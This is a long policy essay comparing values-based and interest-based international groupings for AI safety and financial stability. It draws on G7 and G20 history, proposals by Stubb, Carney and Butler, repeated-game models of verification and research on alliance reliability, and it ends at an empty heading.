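# Shared interests or shared values: how to build international groups for AI safety and financial stability

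## The argument for interests over values, and its critics

Governments cooperate on AI safety and financial stability largely through groups of limited membership, because no world body has the power to regulate either subject. AI safety is the effort to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Financial stability means that banks, markets and payment systems keep working under stress. Problems in either field spread easily across borders, so a group that leaves out an important country may write good rules that don't apply where a problem starts. But admitting every country may prevent the group from writing any rules.

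Shared values and shared interests are competing criteria for choosing an international group's members. A values-based group, such as the Group of Seven (G7), admits countries because they share political commitments, usually democracy, human rights and open markets. An interest-based group, such as the Group of Twenty (G20), admits countries because they face the same problem or can affect it, whatever their political systems. An issue-based group, which deals with one subject, can use either criterion or combine them.

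The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. It grew out of a 1975 summit on the economic troubles that followed the oil shock, and it has no charter or permanent staff. In *France's action in the G7* (2025), the French Foreign Ministry attributes the effectiveness of the group's discussions to shared values, which it lists as democracy, respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms, and free markets.

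Finance ministers and central bank governors started the G20 in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and national leaders have taken part since 2008. Its members are large advanced and emerging economies, including China, India, Russia and all of the G7. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, calls them the world's "major and systemically important economies", meaning that trouble in any of them would hurt the rest, and says they produce 85 percent of global output.

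Those who favour shared interests over shared values as the basis for international groups think that AI safety and financial stability need groups like the G20. Their critics doubt that countries which disagree about basic principles will promise each other much or keep their promises.

### Cooperation without common values

In June 2018 a G7 summit in Canada exposed deep divisions between the United States and its allies. Later that month Ngaire Woods (2018), founding dean of Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, argued in the school's *Does international cooperation require shared values?* that it does not.

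Woods began with the history of democratic values, which had underpinned Western efforts at cooperation for seventy years and which American and European leaders often invoked in NATO and the G7 after the Cold War. By 2018 appeals to those values had lost their force abroad. Russia no longer needed a seat among the Cold War's victors to pursue its aims, and China had become a major power without ever having had one. The appeals were losing force at home too. Anti-establishment movements in Europe and the United States were contesting values that their governments had long taken for granted, Britain had voted to leave the European Union, and President Trump had put tariffs on steel and aluminium from America's closest allies. Europeans were therefore unlikely to bring China, Russia or the Trump administration round to their worldview. Woods compared the hope of doing so with the earlier Western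 belief that joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) would turn China into a liberal democracy.

That leaves interests, which she said must be long-term and strategic. Each government should work out its own, find where they overlap with those of others, and look for "systems of mutual accommodation" that would advance them. One of her examples was aid to poor and fragile states, which the United States and Europe approach through poverty reduction and good governance, and China through infrastructure and its own industrial policy. She thought neither approach would succeed unless each side made room for the other. She also cited Henry Kissinger's proposal for a permanent White House office to manage relations with China, which would keep the two governments in contact whether or not they were on good terms.

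Her examples also show a weakness in her argument. She quoted a forecast by economists that the tariffs would eliminate more than 400,000 jobs in the United States, sixteen for every one saved in steel and aluminium, but the administration imposed them anyway. Western governments were also cutting aid budgets, which she thought was against their own interests. A shared interest can support cooperation only if governments recognise it and will act on it even when that is unpopular at home. Woods had more evidence that values were failing than that interests would do better.

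*Paola Subacchi cautions against efforts to limit multilateral cooperation* (2022) provides some evidence of that second kind. Subacchi, an economist at Queen Mary, University of London, was replying to Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary, who had urged the United States to deepen its ties with countries "committed to a set of core values and principles". Subacchi answered that there is no multilateral cooperation in finance without China. China has the world's second-largest economy and a financial system with assets of nearly 470 percent of its GDP, and it lends more to other governments than any other country does. She argued that if the West shut China out, it would build alternatives. The world's arrangements for rescuing countries in financial trouble would then split, and some countries would be covered by neither part.

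She added that China had just joined the committee of Zambia's creditors and committed itself to the G20's framework for restructuring poor countries' debts. Her other recent case was the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank that China founded. In March 2022 it froze its business with Russia and Belarus, citing financial risk, although China had refused to join the G7 in condemning the invasion of Ukraine. The bank and the Western governments acted alike for different reasons, as an argument from interests would predict. But this cooperation was modest, because nobody negotiated the freeze and nothing would hold it in place if the financial risk went away. The Zambian case is stronger because China accepted a common procedure, though it had money at stake and could hardly hope to recover it alone.

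Michael Manulak, who teaches international affairs at Carleton University in Ottawa, makes the point with a much earlier example in *The False Choice Behind Values-Based Realism* (2026). He recalls that Roosevelt and Churchill designed the United Nations with Stalin and had no illusions about his rule. They wanted to prevent another world war and judged that they needed him to do it.

Countries that share values can still have conflicting interests. In *The End Of History Club*, Nathan Gardels described the G7 in 2023 as united by its values but split over its interests, because American subsidies for chips and clean technology threatened to pull jobs and investment out of Europe and European governments were responding with their own subsidies.

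### Values-based realism and variable geometry

Few leaders in office argue for interests alone. The best-known official position combines interests with values, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, named it "values-based realism". In *Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, Stubb (2024) defined it for his ambassadors as a commitment to universal values of freedom, human rights and international rules that takes account of the world's differences in culture and history. He asked them to look for subjects, such as trade and climate change, on which Finland could pursue common interests with governments that may not share its values.

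A year later, in *The West's Last Chance*, Stubb (2025) set limits by calling some values non-negotiable, namely human rights, the protection of minorities, democracy and the rule of law. He wrote in the same essay that the West cannot solve the world's problems only with "like-minded countries", a phrase diplomats use for countries they assume to share their values, in practice mostly US allies and other democracies. Finland's realism during the Cold War meant compromising its Western values to keep the Soviet Union from attacking again, and Stubb is not proud of the period. He asks whether to buy weapons from a country that violates international law, or to fund a dictatorship that is fighting terrorism, but he offers no rule for such cases and leaves each to be decided when it arises.

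Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has turned the idea into a way of forming groups that he calls variable geometry, in which countries work with different partners on different issues instead of in one fixed group. In *It is time for purpose-built alliances, argues Canada’s prime minister* (The Economist, 2025), he expected coalitions to form around shared interests "and occasionally shared values". On climate, he could imagine combining trade rules from the European Union with technology standards from China and India. He conceded that such coalitions might fragment the world's rules, duplicate work and treat outsiders unfairly, but judged that their speed would outweigh these problems.

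By the following January, Carney was putting values before interests. In *Davos 2026*, his address to the World Economic Forum, Carney (2026) spoke of different coalitions for different issues, based on "common values and interests". He announced new strategic partnerships with China and Qatar in the same speech, so he was clearly willing to deal with non-democracies. On AI, however, he said that Canada was cooperating with "like-minded democracies".

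His reason was that Canada should not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning the great powers and the giant companies that run the world's cloud data centres. Two months later Carney (2026), in *Canadian PM Mark Carney’s Historic Speech at Australian Parliament*, described secure clouds, data and language models that Canada and partners who "share our values" would control themselves, and named Europe, Australia and India. The worry in both speeches is dependence. A group formed to depend less on American and Chinese AI has an obvious reason to leave out the Chinese government, but preventing accidents with powerful AI is a reason to include it, because some of the most capable models come from China.

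In a 2026 article for *The Economist*, *Prepare for a world of ad hoc coalitions*, Carney and Stubb recommended deep integration with countries that share their values and "open-eyed" dealings with those that do not. They suggested that AI coalitions could improve both safety and access, but did not say which countries should belong.

Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Ontario, describes AI in *Carney's Variable Geometry Needs Constraints in the AI Age* (2026) as a stack of separate things, from electricity and chips up to models and their uses. He supports variable geometry over a single list of countries because the countries that could help with a shortage of chips are not the ones needed for model safety. But he fears that without fixed constraints it will slide into deal-making, so he wants some minimum standards, such as the rule of law and security requirements for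 critical infrastructure, to apply in every coalition a country joins.

### The case for one permanent group

The most detailed alternative to variable geometry comes from Creon Butler's *Saving global economic governance from the 'Trump shock'* (2026), published in June 2026 by Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. Butler argues for one permanent alliance of rules-supporting economies without the United States or China, which he calls a "third pole". The "Trump shock" is the American break with post-war economic policy since early 2025.

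Butler grants that coalitions made issue by issue are flexible and let their founders pick the best members for each task, but he thinks the drawbacks outweigh these benefits. Officials would have to set up a new coalition for every problem, and most governments have few officials to spare. The effort's political weight would be divided among many groups. Regular partners would also have less chance to build trust or to trade concessions between subjects. In a standing group with a broad agenda, a country that cares most about access to minerals and one that cares most about bank regulation can each give way on the other's priority to gain on its own. They can't make that trade if each subject has a separate coalition with different members. A permanent group could also hold leaders' meetings, which Butler expects would make emergencies easier to handle.

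His tests for membership concern what governments believe and how they behave abroad. A full member should:

- want to preserve a rules-based world economy;
- favour trade agreements that benefit both sides, and use economic coercion only in defence against someone else's;
- comply with international law and respect the treaties it signs;
- support global public goods such as financial stability, and help to pay for them if it can afford to;
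- follow the established norms and decision-making rules of international organisations;
- be ready to reform those organisations where they work badly or unfairly.

Democracy is not on the list, and Butler says explicitly that the group could include non-democracies. He also wants a pragmatic approach to human rights, although a country with a very poor record would probably be ruled out because other members would find it hard to work with.

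Butler thinks China does not qualify for membership, mainly because of its conduct. It has used economic coercion against Canada, Australia and Japan, it has followed the letter of WTO rules more than their spirit, and it seems to believe, as the United States now does, that a major power may dominate its neighbours. He also argues that China's economy would unbalance the group, that an attack on Taiwan would make its membership impossible, and that its presence would provoke the United States. These further objections would stand even if the Chinese government sincerely came to support the rules. He leaves open whether India should join, since it would add weight to the group but has helped block agreements among smaller sets of countries in the WTO.

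Because founding a group from nothing is so hard, Butler would start with two that exist, the European Union and the twelve countries of the CPTPP, a trade agreement around the Pacific that includes Japan, Canada, Vietnam and the United Kingdom. No one would examine these first members one by one. Together they produce 32 percent of world GDP, compared with 26 percent for the United States and 17 percent for China. But there are at least 39 of them, which Butler admits is a lot, and he lists the risk that some will block decisions.

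For AI, the third pole would mostly be an alliance of customers. Butler wants its members to use American and Chinese AI while limiting the risks to their security and the chances of being coerced later. A large bloc of buyers can bargain hard over the terms of purchase, but it has much less influence over how a laboratory in California or Hangzhou trains its next model. Influencing that would still require dealing with the two governments he leaves out. He accepts that some problems need one or both of them, and he wants the members to negotiate together on those problems. The third pole could therefore exist alongside a wider interest-based group and send a stronger delegation to it.

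### Who writes the rules

Another criticism is that ad hoc coalitions avoid the dispute over international rules without settling it. Zachary Paikin of the Quincy Institute, an American research organisation that argues for restraint in foreign policy, makes this case in *Months On, Carney's Variable Geometry Remains Welcome but Insufficient*. He argues that the present disorder grew out of decades of dispute over the rules and who gets to write them. He also notes that Carney and Stubb talk of partners who do not share their values but rely mostly on existing friends in NATO, the European Union and the G7. In his view, being both principled and pragmatic is "a formula for justifying almost any policy".

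Subacchi's figures for the International Monetary Fund illustrate such a dispute in finance. In 2022 China had 6.1 percent of the votes, slightly less than Japan, and the United States had 16.5 percent. A government in China's position may follow the rules and still want to change them. The same could easily happen with AI. If a coalition of democracies writes a safety standard and invites China to adopt it, Chinese officials can object to how the standard was made without disputing its contents.

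Others report the same grievance from outside the West. In *The Dream Palace of the West*, Kishore Mahbubani (2026) welcomed Stubb's call for dialogue with the global South but doubted that the West was willing to listen. Proposals for coalitions often have democracies write the first draft. For instance, Dennis Snower (2026), in *Learning to govern a fragmented world*, wants the G7 to guide the whole transition. *Middle powers can't run the world* (2026), a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that ad hoc coalitions cannot supply rules that must be global, such as those against the spread of nuclear weapons.

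Paikin proposes treating rival powers and the countries of the global South as "sovereign and equal rule-makers". This is more a principle than a plan, because he does not explain what should happen if equal rule-makers deadlock. Carney's case for smaller coalitions started from that problem, since he thought agreement on reforming the WTO could take decades.

### Three meanings of "values"

These writers use "values" to mean at least three different things, so they disagree less than it seems on some points and more on others. The word can mean a country's political system (its elections, courts and civil liberties). It can mean beliefs about international rules, such as that states should respect borders and not use trade as a weapon. It can also mean trust that a partner will keep its promises.

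The phrase "like-minded democracies" refers to political systems, but Butler's tests are nearly all about international rules. Yellen's "norms and values" were also about international rules, in her words how to operate in the global economy, though Subacchi's reply partly treated them as a reference to political systems. In Canberra, Carney called the trust between Canada and Australia "a strategic asset" and traced it to their similar institutions, which let each country understand how the other's government works and what restrains it. Stubb's essay begins its list of fundamental values with sovereignty, territorial integrity and the ban on the use of force, and includes democracy and the protection of minorities in a separate list of non-negotiable values.

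The three do not always go together. Butler leaves the United States, a democracy, out of his alliance because of how it treats other countries, but he would make Vietnam, a one-party state, a founding member. Russia joined the G7 in 1998, making it the G8. Although the group defines itself by democracy, Russia kept its seat for years while its politics grew more authoritarian. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, the other members suspended it in 2014, when it broke the rules between states by annexing Crimea.

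Woods and Subacchi have good grounds for saying that cooperation does not require similar political systems, but trust is harder to do without. Mutual accommodation works only if each side expects the other to keep the bargain or can quickly find out when it has not. There is a body of formal theory on when inspection and repeated dealings can substitute for trust.

Each meaning would give a group on AI or banking different members. A test of political systems keeps China out as long as the Communist Party rules it. On Butler's reading, a test of beliefs about international rules also keeps China out, but China could join if its conduct changed. For now, this test would exclude the United States as well. Both countries could pass a narrower test of whether a government keeps its promises on one subject, such as reporting dangerous AI incidents or making its banks hold enough capital.

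The historical record can help show which test works best. Under any theory, a group whose members share both values and interests would hold together, so the useful evidence comes from groups under strain. The relevant questions are whom the founders admitted and why, what the members agreed to, what they then did, and what happened when their values or interests diverged.

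## What makes cooperation hold between countries that distrust each other

Countries that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if they expect to go on dealing with each other and can tell when the other side has cheated. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows how strong that expectation must be and how reliably they must be able to detect cheating.

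The usual starting point is a model called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rival governments promise to test dangerous AI models before their companies release them, but each could quietly exempt its own companies. Each would rather both keep the promise than both break it, but each does best if it cheats while the other complies. In the table, higher numbers are better, but their exact sizes are arbitrary.

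| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If the governments make this choice only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A government that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. So both cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by complying.

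Now suppose they face the same choice every year, with no known last year. Let δ (delta) be the weight a government puts on the future, so that a payoff next year is worth δ times the same payoff today. Each government complies until the other cheats, and after that it never complies again. Game theorists call this the grim strategy. A government that always complies gets 3 every year, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A government that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

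3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A government that values next year at least half as much as this year has no reason to cheat if it believes the other government will comply for now and stop if cheated. It doesn't have to like the other government or approve of how it came to power.

The weight a government puts on the future, δ, depends on its patience and on how likely the agreement is to survive. A government that values next year at 90 percent of this year, but sees only an 80 percent chance that the agreement will still exist, has a δ of 0.72. A larger gain from cheating also raises the threshold. If a government thought that cheating on an AI agreement would give it a large lead, worth 13 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.83.

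Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each government expects the other to cheat from the start, both will cheat, however patient they are. Each needs a reason to expect the other to comply, and a history of friendly relations can provide one.

### When cheating is hard to see

The calculation so far assumes that each government sees at once what the other has done. Suppose instead that it detects cheating with probability q in each year. A government that cheats gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3). If the other side catches it, it loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3), and that loss is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

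q × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which simplifies to q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

With δ = 0.8, q must be at least 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so inspectors need to catch at least one violation in four. The threshold is the same for a government that plans to cheat every year until inspectors catch it, because it faces the same gamble each year. With δ = 0.5, inspectors would have to catch every violation, and with any lower δ even that would not be enough.

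The formula relies on some strong assumptions. The first is that the victim can't infer the cheating from its own results, even though its payoff in the table would drop from 3 to 0. This assumption fits cases where the harm comes late or could have other causes, such as when a company skips a safety test on a model that has not yet failed. The others are that detection ends cooperation for good, that inspectors never accuse an honest government, and that cheating they miss in one year is never discovered later.

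False accusations would be a serious problem for the grim strategy. If inspectors wrongly accused a country in one year out of twenty, an agreement that everybody honoured would last twenty years on average. A temporary penalty is safer and can still deter cheating. With δ = 0.8 and certain detection, suspending cooperation for two years is enough. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the suspension must last four years.

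Verification, meaning any reliable way of checking what the other side does, can therefore replace much of the trust that cooperation would otherwise need. Shared values may still help by raising q and δ in the formula. Courts, legislatures and a free press make a government's conduct easier to see, which raises q without inspectors. Stable institutions can make a promise more likely to outlast the leader who made it, which raises δ. Raising δ from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts the detection rate that the agreement needs from 67 percent to 25 percent. But rivals can also raise q by letting inspectors in, and a change of government in a democracy can lower δ.

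Detecting violations helps only if a government responds to them. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) discusses the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the fleets of the main naval powers. The treaty let its members convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser, the *Atago*, exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those that officials knew of or suspected. In the formula, q should therefore be the chance that a government both detects cheating and acts on it. If it detects half of all violations and responds to half of those, q is 0.25.

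The international law scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues criticise, think detection alone can deter violations, because a state gains less from a violation that others are likely to discover. That is plausible when cheating benefits a state only while it stays secret, but a country that builds extra warships still has them after others find out.

### Why the source of the risk belongs in the group

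Repeated dealings can hold an agreement together, but only among the countries that join it, and which countries join can matter a lot. Suppose two AI developers work in rival countries, and each has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, independently of the other. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or 9.75 percent. Suppose also that good safety rules can reduce a developer's risk to 1 percent.

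| Who follows the rules | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither developer | 9.75% | 64% |
| One developer | 5.95% | 46% |
| Both developers | 1.99% | 18% |

A group that includes only one of the two countries can't get the yearly risk below 5 percent, even if it makes its own developer perfectly safe. Adding the other country would lower the risk more than any stricter rules at home. Adding a third country whose developer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster would make almost no difference, however friendly or democratic that country was. Countries without a dangerous developer may still belong in the group if they can affect the risk in another way, for instance by making the chips.

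The example assumes that the outsider doesn't react, but it might. Customers and engineers could move to the developer with fewer rules, which might then grow faster and take more risks. If its yearly risk rose from 5 to 9 percent, the joint risk would be 9.91 percent, slightly higher than before anyone adopted rules. The same thing can happen in finance when strict rules for banks in one country push risky lending into another.

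Large groups still find it hard to agree, so this is not an argument for admitting every country. Founders can use the arithmetic only to identify the countries whose absence would hurt them most. It also assumes that the second country would follow the rules once it joined, and the group may need a penalty to ensure that.

### Public goods and club goods

Economists call a benefit a public good if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. A lower chance of a worldwide AI disaster is a public good, and so is a stable financial system. A club good is also shared without being used up, but its members can exclude outsiders. Safety test results that governments share only among themselves are a club good, as is membership in a common payment system with spare capacity.

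The difference determines how a group can punish a member. If ten countries each pay 2 for a programme, and each contribution gives every country a benefit of 1, then each country gets 10 and is 8 better off. A country that stops paying still gets 9 from the others' contributions and spends nothing, so it gains 1 by cheating.

If the benefit is a public good, the other nine can punish the cheater only by stopping their own payments. Each would then give up the 7 it still gets from the programme to hurt one country. Most would rather put up with the cheating, and the cheater knows it. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell, whom Downs and colleagues quote, observed that governments that answer a violation by breaking the agreement themselves also harm those who kept it, and may not hurt the violator enough to change its behaviour. If the benefit is a club good, the nine can exclude the cheater,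 which then gets nothing while they keep their 7.

A group that produces a public good can get round the free-rider problem by attaching a club good to it, meaning a benefit that the group can withhold. Members could make access to advanced chips or to one another's markets depend on following the safety rules. American law has linked trade to conservation by threatening import restrictions on countries that undermine fishery and wildlife agreements. The Financial Action Task Force, the money-laundering watchdog, achieves a similar effect by blacklisting countries.

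But the threat of exclusion only works on a country that wants what the group offers and can't get it elsewhere. Subacchi warns that China would build its own alternatives. Each new alternative would weaken the next threat of exclusion. Expelling the country where the danger comes from also costs the group its influence over that danger. The penalty therefore has to be severe enough that the group rarely has to use it, or milder than expulsion, such as withholding one benefit while talks continue.

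### Do countries with similar political systems cooperate better?

The best-known evidence that democracies cooperate more concerns trade. In *Why Democracies Cooperate More*, Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff (2002) studied which pairs of countries formed or joined preferential trade agreements between 1951 and 1992. Members of these agreements lower trade barriers for one another. The data contain 223,568 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year. The study scored every country from −10 (highly autocratic) to 10 (highly democratic) and controlled for the size of the economies, distance, alliances, colonial ties and several other factors.

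In a typical year, two highly democratic countries had a 0.57 percent chance of entering an agreement, compared with 0.28 percent for a democracy and an autocracy and 0.13 percent for two autocracies. Democratic pairs were about four times as likely as autocratic pairs to enter an agreement, or about three times as likely under a different measure of democracy.

This is weaker support for values-based groups than it first appears, because two autocracies cooperated less than an autocracy and a democracy did. If similarity were what mattered, they should have cooperated more. Mansfield and colleagues attribute the pattern to elections. When the economy does badly, voters can't tell whether the cause is bad luck or a government that has protected favoured industries at their expense. A trade agreement helps them find out, because foreign governments will complain loudly if their leader breaks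 it. Leaders who could lose an election therefore gain more from signing one than autocrats do, whoever the partner is.

So the study gives a reason to want democracies as partners, but no reason for democracies to deal only with each other. The alarm also depends on someone outside the country watching and reporting, which is a form of verification. The odds of entering an agreement were almost twice as high for allies as for other pairs of countries, though an alliance can reflect common values as well as common interests. The estimated effect of a military dispute was negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

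The same three researchers made the related claim that two democracies agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy do. Dai (2002) directly challenged this in *Political Regimes and International Trade*, finding that the result depends on what the decision makers in each country want.

The main evidence on whether states keep the agreements they sign comes from military alliances. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) examined commitments between 1816 and 1944 and found that states honoured them about 75 percent of the time. Non-democracies and major powers were more likely to break their commitments, which Leeds expected because both face milder consequences for doing so. Changes in a state's power or in how it made policy also strongly predicted broken commitments. The finding about major powers is awkward for a group on AI, since it applies to the United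 States as well as China.

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, dispute the claim that democracies make more reliable allies. Earlier researchers had noticed that alliances between democracies last longer and had taken this as a sign of reliability. Gartzke and Gleditsch reply that states form alliances to make their promises believable, and that a long-lasting alliance doesn't show that its members will fight for each other.

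Later estimates of the overall record are lower. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found that states honoured only 50 percent of their commitments, with a sharp difference between earlier and later periods. The most recent estimate, by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, is that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances tested by war over two centuries. They too found lower reliability after the Second World War, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for the difference. The estimates range from half to three-quarters, depending on the period and on what counts as keeping a promise.

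*Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences* (Nieman and Gibler, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that democracies keep their word better than other states. It examines how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001, considering each state's political system together with the dangers around it. Democracies cluster in peaceful regions, where allies seldom have to fight for one another and so have few occasions to break a promise. Once they allowed for this, Nieman and Gibler found democracies no more reliable than other states. They mention France, which abandoned Czechoslovakia, a fellow democracy, in 1938.

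Researchers also disagree about whether democracies get along because of their political systems or because they want similar things. In *Preferences and the Democratic Peace*, Gartzke used countries' votes in the United Nations General Assembly to measure how similar their preferences are, and found that this similarity accounts for much of the lack of armed disputes between democracies. John Oneal and Bruce Russett replied that democracy itself leads countries to vote alike. If they are right, shared values produce some of the shared interests, and no statistical test will separate the two cleanly. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012) found that democracies ally eagerly with each other when there are few of them, and that other mutual interests matter more as democracy becomes common.

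These results come from trade agreements and wartime alliances, so they apply only loosely to rules for banks or AI models. They support the view that elected leaders have an extra reason to sign agreements that others will monitor. The evidence that elected leaders are better at keeping their promises is much weaker.

### High compliance can mean that a promise asked for little

Nieman and Gibler's point about untested alliances has a counterpart for treaties. In the early 1990s, scholars including the Chayeses argued that states generally comply with their agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. They attributed most violations to unclear wording, weak administration or events beyond a government's control, so their remedies were better ways to settle disputes, more openness and practical help.

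Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but attributed it to governments' choice of which treaties to sign. Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect members to break. They compared this to a school orchestra that may make as few mistakes after its rehearsals are cut because it now plays easier music. A researcher who only counts the mistakes will wrongly conclude that rehearsals don't matter.

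They proposed looking at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They then used a version of the repeated game to show why depth needs enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them, with δ at 0.95. A 5 percent cut holds if each side can threaten two periods of renewed high tariffs. Deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the agreement's value, so they need longer punishments. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

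Arms control and trade agreements fit the argument that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and the second allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, so both were easy to comply with. In trade, enforcement grew as commitments deepened. Under the old world trade rules, an accused country could veto the findings against it, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which came with deeper commitments in the 1990s, made approval of retaliation almost automatic.

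Some treaties from the end of the Cold War are exceptions. They eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe and cut strategic warheads by 40 percent without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspect that these treaties changed less than they appear to, because the Soviet system that would have built and kept the weapons was collapsing. They may be right, but nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so a critic could explain away almost any success in the same way.

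They also concede that their argument covers only agreements that members are tempted to break. If banks in two countries need a common format for payment messages, each government wants to use whatever the other uses, so neither needs to threaten the other. Some agreements on AI are similar, such as those on how to describe the results of a safety test. A promise to delay a profitable model that failed the test is much harder to keep. A high compliance score for a G7 summit therefore means little without knowing which kind of promise the members made and whether they would have done the same thing anyway.

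## The G7: what a group built on shared values does well and badly

The G7 grew out of private talks among finance ministers. In March 1973, as the post-war system of fixed exchange rates was collapsing, US Treasury secretary George Shultz invited his British, French and West German counterparts to the White House library. Japan's minister joined them later that year. In 1974 two of the group, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and Helmut Schmidt, became the leaders of France and West Germany, and they wanted heads of government to hold similar talks. Giscard invited the leaders of the United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan and Italy to the château of Rambouillet, near Paris, in November 1975. Canada joined in 1976, and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, began taking part in 1977.

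The founders said in their declaration that each of them governed "an open, democratic society". They also led the largest economies outside the communist world, and the oil shock had hurt them all. Since choosing members by values or by interests would have produced almost the same group, the choice of founders is poor evidence for which mattered more.

Russia's membership is better evidence. Western leaders brought Russia into the group in the 1990s partly to encourage its democratic reforms and partly to make NATO's expansion easier for it to accept. Even after Russia joined in 1998, the finance ministers kept meeting as seven. When the other members suspended Russia over Crimea in 2014, they cancelled the summit it was due to host in Sochi and met in Brussels instead.

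Donald Trump has often said that excluding Russia from the G8 was a mistake. Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, says he told American troops in November 2026 that the G8 was more powerful than the G7. He complained that the members talk only about Russia at their meetings, and said he asks them why Russia is not there. This is an argument from interests, since it would give a seat to the country at the centre of the problem whatever its conduct.

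The G7's members take turns hosting for a year. The host sets the agenda and invites guests, and the leaders' personal envoys, called sherpas, negotiate the texts. A joint statement needs every member's agreement. The G7 has no treaty or permanent staff, so officials in the member governments do the work. For its 2026 presidency, France planned seven series of ministerial meetings and almost 60 working groups (Kirton, 2026, *Promising but Precarious Prospects for the G7 Evian Summit’s Significant Performance*).

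Hamre, Cha and colleagues (2024) consulted former sherpas for *"Bending" the Architecture*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation. The sherpas praised this informality because it lets leaders speak frankly and act fast. The informality also lets a new host drop the previous host's priorities. Hamre and colleagues complained that Italy's agenda for 2024 turned to migration and largely ignored the work on AI and cyber defence that Japan had begun in 2023. They were too pessimistic about AI, since the leaders made 25 commitments on it in Italy, compared with six in Japan.

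### The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine

The G7 has seldom worked as well as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within four days its members had agreed to cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, and had frozen the Russian central bank's reserves in their countries, which were worth about $300 billion, nearly half of Russia's total. The members had to act quickly and together, because Russia could have moved its money to any member that held back.

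Stopping Russia's oil exports would have raised prices for everyone, so the members tried to keep the oil flowing but reduce what Russia earned from it. From December 2022, the G7, the European Union and Australia allowed their companies to ship, insure or finance Russian crude for other countries only if the buyer paid $60 a barrel or less. This gave the group some influence over sales between countries that had not joined, because European firms insured most of the world's tankers. Members made exceptions for themselves. Japan, for example, exempted oil from a project on the Russian island of Sakhalin, which it relied on for gas.

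The third measure used the frozen reserves without confiscating them. Most of the money is held at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments, and it earns interest there. At their 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the leaders agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and use the interest to repay the loan. The United States and the European Union each provided about $20 billion, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom provided the rest. Repaying the loan from the interest will take many years, so the lenders need the reserves to stay frozen. American officials worried about this in 2024 because a single EU government could then have ended the freeze by refusing to renew it.

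The loan reached Ukraine, but the damage to Russia was smaller than many expected. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 percent that year. It shrank by a little over 1 percent, and in 2023 it grew by about 4 percent as the government spent heavily on the war. Russia's budget revenue from oil and gas fell by about a quarter in 2023, partly because world prices fell and Russia lost European gas customers. Russia built up a "shadow fleet" of old tankers that used other insurers, and by the second half of 2023 it was selling much of its oil above the price cap, mostly to India and China.

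The G7 was therefore good at using what its members controlled (their currencies, banks and insurers) but could do much less about countries that saw no reason to join. It is hard to say how much of its unity came from values, because Russia had both attacked a democracy and started a large war next to the European Union, and both gave the members a reason to act.

Their unity weakened when American policy changed. In September 2025 the European Union and Britain lowered the cap to $47.60 without the United States. The United States imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies that October, but it still received the lowest possible mark when researchers graded the members on a 2025 promise to explore every way of increasing the pressure on Russia.

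### How the compliance scores work

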